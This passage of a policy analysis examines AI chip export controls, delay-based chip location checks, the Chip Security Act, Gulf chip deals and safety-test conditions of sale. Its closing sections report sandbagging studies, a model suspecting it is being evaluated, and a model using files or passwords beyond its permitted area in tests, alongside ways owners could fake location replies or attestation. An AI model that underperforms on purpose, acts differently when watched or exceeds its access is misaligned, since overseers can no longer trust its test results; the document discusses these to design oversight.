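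Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that BIS or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The evidence so far supports her more strongly on the screening of buyers than on what happened to the chips, about which the public knows very little.

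### Pressure to approve

Haste may be part of the explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a claim that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, report that the department cleared Chinese companies despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

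The accounts of Kessler's conduct come from anonymous sources, and a manager may have good reasons to hurry a slow office. But under this rule BIS does most of its checking before it grants the licence, so if staff rush that review, no scheduled inspection will later catch what they missed.

### The case for selling

Kessler argued publicly in January that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang went further, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* also describes the policy as a compromise between people who opposed any exports and people who feared handing the market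 to Chinese competitors.

Events in 2026 weakened this argument. Beijing was discouraging purchases because it feared a cutoff, and Nvidia stopped shipping about three months after the first deliveries. A Chinese company planning its next data centre would now be rash to depend on the H200.

A better reason to license sales is that BIS gets information it doesn't have for smuggled chips: the stated buyer, a list of intended remote users, and a description of the site's security. Legal H200s may also reduce demand for smuggled chips of similar power, though not for smuggled Blackwell chips. But these benefits depend on the buyers being real and the records being up to date, and the rule does little to ensure either after delivery.

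The halt has also made the promises harder to enforce. A buyer expecting another 50,000 chips next year has a reason to keep its promises about the first 50,000. If it expects no more, it has less to lose, although BIS could still blacklist it and cut off its other American supplies.

### The government's 25%

The government collects its share by having the chips pass through the United States, where it charges a 25% tariff. It probably uses this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If the tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of sales in the latest reported quarter, it raised about $600 million, more than the administration requested for BIS for all of fiscal 2027.

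A government that earns money from each sale has a reason not to discover breaches, because a serious one would put later sales at risk. But the money is probably not the main problem. The tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, not to the officials who review licences, and $600 million is tiny compared with the federal budget. Governments also hesitated to confirm breaches of arms sale conditions when alliances and large orders were at stake. Trump had told Xi about the H200 decision in advance, so finding that buyers had broken their promises could have embarrassed both presidents even if the tariff had raised nothing.

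Parts of the government also acted on different interests. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say that Trump three times approved action to curb Nvidia's chip sales to China, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it. If they are right, Trump was willing to give up some of the 25% he had negotiated, and the resistance came from the department that both grants the licences and looks for violations.

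Separating those two jobs would help more than abolishing the tariff. Another agency could choose which licensed buyers to inspect and report the results to Congress. The tariff could also pay for the inspections, since even ten times Grunewald's estimate of the yearly cost of auditing a million chips would be about 4% of one quarter's revenue. Access would be harder to arrange than funding, because American inspectors need China's cooperation to work there. BIS could grant licences only if the buyer agrees to inspections and Beijing permits them, but with Nvidia no longer shipping, neither has much reason to agree.

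## Location checks built into chips

American officials need China's permission to inspect chips there, and they have too few staff to visit most sites elsewhere. Delay-based location verification would let them check a chip's location over the internet instead. A checker sends the chip a message and uses the time before the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

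### Timing a reply

To confirm that a chip is where it is supposed to be, such as a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the checker needs "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers in known locations.

1. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
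4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The owner can't prepare replies in advance because the number is random, and no other computer can answer for the chip because only that chip has the key. A computer in Malaysia could forward the message to a chip in China, but the reply would arrive late because of the extra trip to China and back.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and return, so the distance d is at most:

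d = v × t ÷ 2

The signal's speed limits the chip's distance from the server to 100 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It can't be in China, because the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds.

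| Round trip to Kuala Lumpur | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The Kuala Lumpur area |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | Peninsular Malaysia, Singapore, or nearby parts of Indonesia and Thailand |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | A larger part of Southeast Asia, but not China |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | Southeast Asia or southern China |

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply of 25 milliseconds proves little, because it could come from southern China or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested connection. To reduce the effect of congestion, the checker can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply.

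The landmark also has to be in the right place. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server there in 5 milliseconds could be in China. To rule that out, the checker would need a reply within about a millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip belongs.

They also describe how an owner might cheat by slowing replies down, sending them over unusually fast private lines, or taking control of a landmark server. The first two matter less if the checker uses reply time only to set a maximum distance, because extra delay can't make a chip look closer and no private line is faster than light. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious checker could allow 150 km per millisecond of reply time. A 5-millisecond reply would then place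 the chip within 750 km, which still rules out China.

Losing control of a server or a key would be more serious. Whoever runs a landmark server can report a false response time, and anyone who copied a chip's secret key could answer from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. The method depends on the key being very hard to copy.

### Boxed chips and rented chips

The check works only once someone has installed the chip, switched it on and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald accept that it would not detect diversion in transit. That is a large gap, because in the alleged Supermicro scheme a logistics firm repacked the servers on their way to China.

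Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips. This can work well for a suspicious order, but officials have to suspect the right one.

BIS could also narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. With a 60-day deadline, the missing replies would have alerted BIS by about mid-July, five months before one of its officers visited the warehouse.

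Rented chips would pass every location test, whatever the deadline. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right that location alone can't distinguish the two. Its objection that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale is less convincing, because export controls would need only an occasional reply showing that the chip is not in China.

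Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is computing. Proving which software ran, or that a model passed a test, requires other kinds of attestation, which the next section covers.

### A prototype, a simulation and a price

Researchers have built what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary version of the method for Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, so a checker might not need to build a new network. The prototype shows that a chip already on the market can support the check, but not how the method would perform against an owner trying to cheat.

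Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how accurate these checks are across many working data centres. The best available figure, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is easily enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

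CSET has done the most detailed comparison with other methods. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections fell short on security, though Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns "high". The disagreement may be about how well staff can recognise a relabelled chip.

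The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one particular assumption about costs or smuggling rates. But a simulation can only include the kinds of cheating its designers thought of, and a prepared smuggler might get around either method. Feldgoise says that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections are still useful as a follow-up.

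The cost estimates come from IAPS. It put the firmware, the built-in software that would let the chip answer, at under $1 million. It also estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the range:

- 100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year
- 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

Grunewald's estimate for private auditors was also about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, so timed replies are not necessarily cheaper in total. But timed replies would test every connected chip, as often as the checker liked. Daily replies would also leave little time between checks to use a chip in China and bring it back. Even if IAPS's estimates are several times too low, cost is a weak objection when a single buyer spends billions of dollars on chips.

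### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this job. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. At the time Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The company later made the tool free and open source, so outsiders can examine the code.

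Nvidia then began to use the tool for compliance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

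This is a real step because it makes location verification a condition of buying rather than an option. But Nvidia's figure of 100,000 GPUs is lower than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone had imported, and no outsider has checked it. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The requirement may also miss buyers that are not neoclouds. Company-1, for example, allegedly claimed to be buying servers for its own use.

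It is unclear how the tool establishes location. In late 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing a check based on communication delays with its own servers. Voltgrid News describes the current tool as relying on signed self-reports. Nvidia reportedly supports these only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100 and H200, although the prototype worked on an H100. A signature proves which chip sent the report, but without a timing check it doesn't prove where the chip is.

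Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, but it has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times. BIS should get the raw reply times and signatures, and a record of any chips that fail to respond, rather than rely on Nvidia's summary, because the company has publicly defended Megaspeed.

Nvidia's public position on chip smuggling has changed. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The board reinstated him as chief executive in late November 2026, and on 3 December he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

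### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved that bill in March 2026.

The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern. The law on weapons monitoring has a similar qualification.

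The bill does not require timed replies. It allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would also count. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* campaign points out that this flexibility helps data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons. The flexibility also means that Commerce could satisfy the law with a quite weak mechanism. CSET judged that inventory tools fall short on security, and an owner that compiles its own inventory can omit chips.

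Rehman objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, so a buyer could prepare for them. Commerce could still order surprise visits under that wording, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. The original bill allowed 180 days, and IAPS estimated that Nvidia could deploy the technology in as little as six months. A longer period is easier to defend if Commerce uses it to test the method independently.

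Under the 2025 version, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This reporting could be as useful as the tracking. If Nvidia had such evidence when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, it would have had to tell BIS promptly under this rule.

An earlier version of the bill says that nobody may read it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch (a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). Under that wording, Commerce could not cite the Act as a reason to demand a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one. Supporters sometimes overstate what the bill forbids. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, quotes this clause but says that the bill "explicitly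 forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported it for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the details may differ from the March version. If the bill passes in December 2026 with the one-year period intact, exported chips might not need a security mechanism until December 2027.

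The requirement would mainly affect new sales. Under the March text, a chip already running abroad would need a mechanism only if someone re-exported or transferred it, and a smuggler would be unlikely to report doing either.

### Backdoors, trust and sovereignty

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about his account. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's later decision to require its own tool makes his account easier to believe. The association's objection that the requirements are untested is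 fairer than its suggestion that they may be infeasible.

A more technical worry is that tracking would create security holes. Nvidia has argued publicly against building backdoors and kill switches into chips. A timed reply needs neither, and it doesn't give the checker access to the customer's data. But the chip would need extra software to communicate with outside servers, and attackers could exploit any mistakes in it. The register of chips would also be sensitive, because it would reveal where a country keeps its computing power. Designers can reduce these risks, though not eliminate them, by restricting the software to signing and sending replies and by letting outsiders examine it.

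China has already used the issue against Nvidia. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Transformer suggests that the American tracking bill had added to the Chinese concerns. The summons gave Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, whether or not the regulator believed the allegation.

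This supports the industry's argument that tracking could drive foreign customers away from American firms and perhaps benefit Huawei, China's leading chipmaker. The risk is probably greatest in China, where the government was discouraging purchases anyway. Elsewhere, buyers may care more about getting chips than about being tracked. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. He also worried about "vilifying an entire region". One seller's view is weak evidence, but it suggests a practical compromise, with BIS giving faster licences to buyers who accept tracking.

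Some Chinese scholars object more broadly that monitoring a chip for its whole life extends American power into other countries. India raised a similar objection to weapons inspections. Supporters of tracking usually reply, correctly, that it adds no new legal claim because American export law already applies to a chip after resale. But that claim has little effect on a foreign company when officials can seldom enforce it, while a chip that reports to an American server every day would remind the company of it constantly. Governments could make tracking more acceptable by running landmark servers jointly or by giving the host country the same results that BIS receives.

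Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the United States wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might not want to for much longer. The H200 approvals seemed to prove him right. But one of the bills now attached to the defence package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so restrictions on the most powerful chips look likely to continue.

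### When a chip stops answering

The easiest way for a smuggler to avoid a location check is to disconnect the chip. The checker then has no response time to measure, and the missing reply is the only evidence.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check needs follow-up, as an overdue weapons inventory does. The chip could be broken, switched off, behind a new firewall or smuggled to Shenzhen. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the checks would still help BIS direct its limited staff towards suspicious activity.

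How much location checks help depends on the number of false alarms. If the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers fail at the 0.45% yearly rate found at the American supercomputing centre, about 450 will stop responding each year, or nine a week. Temporary outages would add far more. If 1% of the chips failed to respond on a typical day, the list of chips to investigate would have 1,000 entries, while BIS makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods. In Ukraine, so many weapons were overdue for a count that being on the overdue list revealed very little about any one weapon.

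BIS could sort the alarms by ignoring short gaps and looking for groups of chips that stop responding together. A single chip's silence for a day almost certainly has an innocent cause, but BIS would need an explanation if two thousand chips sold to the same buyer stopped responding in the same week and stayed silent for a month. It could first ask the owner to reconnect them, then request a live video tour, and send an inspector if the answers were unsatisfactory.

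Since the owner can switch a working chip back on and return a broken one, BIS could make the owner responsible for clearing the alarm. It could hold up further licences until the owner has accounted for every chip that stopped responding. Without a rule like that, many alarms would probably add to BIS's backlog of unfinished checks.

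## Safety tests as a condition of sale

A chip can pass a location check every day while being used to train a model that helps people make biological weapons. Governments worried about this could make safety tests a condition of sale (an eval requirement). The large Gulf chip deals are a good place to look for one, because the buyers badly wanted the chips and the United States could ask for a lot.

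### What the Gulf deals ask for

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and took a seat on its board. G42 had ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms, so Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, though both governments had a say in it, according to the CSET study *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025).

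The text of the agreement is secret, but public statements describe some of its terms. G42 promised to follow American export law, tighten its security, keep out Chinese customers and prevent diversion. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The agreement seems to cover only the part of G42's data centres where Microsoft runs its own cloud.

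According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for "responsible AI", cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. "Responsible AI" is the closest thing to a safety term, but it could refer to tests for dangerous capabilities or to a policy on biased answers, and outsiders can't tell which without the agreement's text. Chavez mentions no model test among the known terms.

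In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* reports that G42 will run the chips under its own compliance system, the "Regulated Technology Environment". Chavez had expected the licences to ban Chinese equipment and staff and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights. All these terms concern who can access the chips.

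In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring a licence for Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The general rules on forbidden users and uses still apply to them, and the new rule adds no test for models.

This change matters for eval requirements because BIS can attach licence conditions only to sales that need a licence. BIS will soon have another chance to set such conditions, since the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep the exemption, and BIS could ask for safety tests in return.

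### A programme with room for a test

BIS also has a programme designed for detailed conditions. The Data Center Validated End User programme, created in October 2024, lets approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each export. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires an applicant to list its current and potential customers, describe its security plans, and show how much computing power each type of use requires. Officials also consider whether the host government has given assurances about safe and secure use.

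An approved data centre has to keep inventory logs, report to BIS twice a year and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. It may not hand the chips to anyone else in the country. BIS can add conditions to suit the risk, probably including a safety test, but its examples cover only security, inspections, forbidden users and limits on computing power.

Few companies seem to want this status. By October 2025, Chavez had found no Gulf company in the programme, perhaps because its requirements are strict or because governments prefer individually negotiated deals. He also warns that the programme would not necessarily let American officials see clearly how operators train and deploy models.

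### G42's two promises

In late February 2026, G42 announced plans for an "assurance framework" to give the United States more information about the company's American chips (The National, 2026). G42 says the framework will continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company also intends to track work on the chips cryptographically, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

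This system could provide better evidence about users than most chip buyers offer. But the UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot and quotes an American official who calls it "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably change or abandon it. A record of tokens could also show that a customer used a model heavily without showing whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

G42 has made a separate promise about that kind of risk. In February 2025, it published a safety framework for its most advanced models that includes independent audits and thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities (G42, 2025). The framework followed commitments G42 signed at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

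| Arrangement | Security and reporting | Model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Customer checks, quarterly reviews, penalties | "Responsible AI", wording unpublished |
| Validated End User programme, 2024 | Inventory logs, reports twice a year, on-site reviews | No test among the sample conditions |
| G42 and HUMAIN approvals, 2025 | "Rigorous" requirements, details unpublished | None disclosed |
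| UAE exemption, 2026 | General rules on users and uses | None |
| G42's assurance framework, 2026 | Location, control and use of chips | None |

No published term makes G42's access to chips depend on its safety framework. BIS could add such a condition when the exemption comes up for renewal, which would save officials from inventing tests. BIS would need to specify a fixed version of the framework, because otherwise G42 could loosen the thresholds whenever a model came close to them.

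### A model clause

Suppose a sale did include an eval requirement, worded like this: "No model trained on these chips is deployed before passing tests X and Y." To confirm that the buyer had complied, a checker would have to establish five things:

1. The buyer declared every model that the clause covers.
2. The deployed model is the one that the tester examined.
3. The tester ran the right test, and ran it properly.
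4. The model did not behave differently because it was being tested.
5. The buyer acted on the result.

All five have to be true. If a checker were 90% sure of each, and the five were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### Finding undeclared models

A data centre's records can show roughly how much computing a customer has done. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this calculation:

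C = S × u × t × n

C is the total number of calculations, S is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed used, t is the time in seconds and n is the number of chips. C measures the work done over a period, which makes it more relevant to training than TPP.

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their top speed:

C = 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ calculations

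If the customer has declared one model that took 4 × 10²³ calculations to train, the auditor should ask what the other 6 × 10²³ were for. The customer might answer that they went to running a finished model for its users. Power and network data could help check this, because a large training run typically keeps the chips steadily busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But this check is becoming less reliable, because developers now do part of their training by having a model generate large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which looks much like ordinary use.

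*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a stronger check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training data and settings. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training and compare the results with the snapshots. A snapshot that matched no declared model would reveal a secret training run. The method requires new chip firmware and someone to examine the training data, which is often among a developer's most valuable secrets.

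Even complete records from one data centre would not cover a model trained elsewhere, much as inspectors in Iraq missed work at undeclared sites. A developer could also do 95% of the training on chips with no conditions attached and the last 5% on the monitored ones. The clause would have to specify whether such a model counts as "trained on these chips".

The clause would also have to set a size below which models are exempt. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A clause limited to models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could miss those uses, but covering every model would leave auditors with too many small, harmless ones to check.

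### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

A tester can identify a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash. If the servers that run the model can attest to the hash of the file they have loaded, the checker only needs to compare that hash with the tested model's.

However, developers update their models often, and every update produces a new hash. Repeating all the tests each time would be expensive, but even a tiny update can weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. An auditor would not notice a job that small in a data centre's computing records. A sensible compromise would be to run a short automated test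 after every update and the full tests after larger changes or at fixed intervals.

If the servers can't attest to what they are running, a checker can compare the model's answers with those of the tested version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same prompts to a known copy of a model and to a commercial service, then measured how much the two sets of answers differed. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from the originals'.

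The 11 services may not have been dishonest, since many companies compress models to save money, which changes the answers slightly. But a safety tester should know about the compression, because the test results may not apply to the compressed version. A dishonest provider could also recognise the checker's account and send only the checker's prompts to the tested model, so the checker should buy access anonymously.

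A provider that is willing to cooperate can leave better evidence. Ong and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had the server save a compact record of the model's internal calculations as it wrote each answer. A checker with a copy of the model can repeat the calculations and compare. In their experiments, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that wrote a billion tokens a day would have to store only about 8 gigabytes:

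1,000,000,000 ÷ 32 × 258 ≈ 8.1 billion bytes

The checker still needs a way to make sure the provider saves records for all its answers. Otherwise, the provider could run the untested model on servers that keep no records.

### Running the right test

A developer does not want to give a tester its model weights, and the tester does not want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, 2025) proposes keeping both secret by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner.

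1. The developer sends the model to the protected environment in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the test.
2. The hardware records the hash of each.
3. The protected environment runs the test.
4. It issues a signed result that names the model, the test and the score.

The method also lets users check later that they are talking to the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model. This shows that the method works for a fairly small model and automated tests. It would be harder to use with a frontier model spread across many chips, or for tests in which human experts spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model.

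Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) compared language models running on Nvidia chips with the protected mode on and off. The protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the delay came mostly from the encrypted traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. For larger models and longer texts, the slowdown was close to zero.

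Physical attacks are more worrying. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and showed that the stolen keys could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's chips. A data-centre owner who wanted to forge a test result would have physical access to the server and plenty of time to attempt such an attack.

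The tester could avoid this by running the test on a computer at a neutral site that neither the buyer nor the developer can enter. The result would then no longer depend on hardware the buyer controls. However, the developer would have to trust the site with its encrypted weights, and many developers would object to that on grounds of secrecy.

The tests also have to be meaningful, and a benchmark named in a 2026 licence could be obsolete by 2028. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* addresses a similar problem. Because BIS can't specify future chip security features precisely, the paper suggests that it set goals, make companies prove they have met them, and use discretion in approving applications. An eval requirement could likewise name approved testers and the dangers they must test for, but let the testers choose the exact questions. This gives the testers a lot of power,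 so BIS should choose them, not the buyer.

### Models that notice the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The laboratories had run the right tests on the right cars and still got misleading results. An attested safety test could fail in the same way, because a signature proves what the model answered in the test but not how it behaves afterwards.

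Developers can deliberately make a model do badly on a safety test. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on ordinary questions stayed roughly the same. A buyer could train its model to do the same to pass a test for dangerous capabilities.

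A model can also recognise a test even if nobody intended it to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

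That figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks as well, its suspicion would give it little basis for behaving differently in tests. If it did so in only 2%, it could tell tests from real use quite well, and good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside them.

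Anthropic's results are hard to interpret for this reason. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that the model used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The new model would pass under a licence that set the limit at 5%. But it also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Much of the improvement may be real, but how much can't be determined from the test.

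Testers can partly guard against models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. They can build tests from records of real work so that fewer details give the test away. They can also keep checking a sample of the model's work after release, when it would have to keep up any pretence for months. For dangerous capabilities, they can train a copy of the model to perform as well as it can, which makes it harder for the model to hide its abilities. This training requires access to the weights, and it is better for finding out what a model can do than for predicting what it will do.

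An evaluation clause would therefore be more reliable if it relied on capability tests, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, than if it relied on tests of honesty or obedience. If the model has a dangerous capability, the clause can require safeguards before release and require testers to try to break them.

### Resident evaluators

A test result is useful only if the developer acts on it. If a model failed a biological test and the company released it days later with a promise to fix it afterward, the signed result would be accurate but would not have prevented the release.

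A developer could also repeat a test until the model passed. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Someone has to be inside the company to find out about failed attempts and ignored results. AI companies in the United States have begun to allow this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

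OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's early work at Anthropic shows why inside access is valuable. On 5 November METR published an assessment, based partly on internal data, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration. An outside tester who saw only the finished models would have struggled to challenge the company's account.

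The same assessment shows how a company can limit what outsiders learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a government relying on such a report to enforce a licence would need to see the full version.

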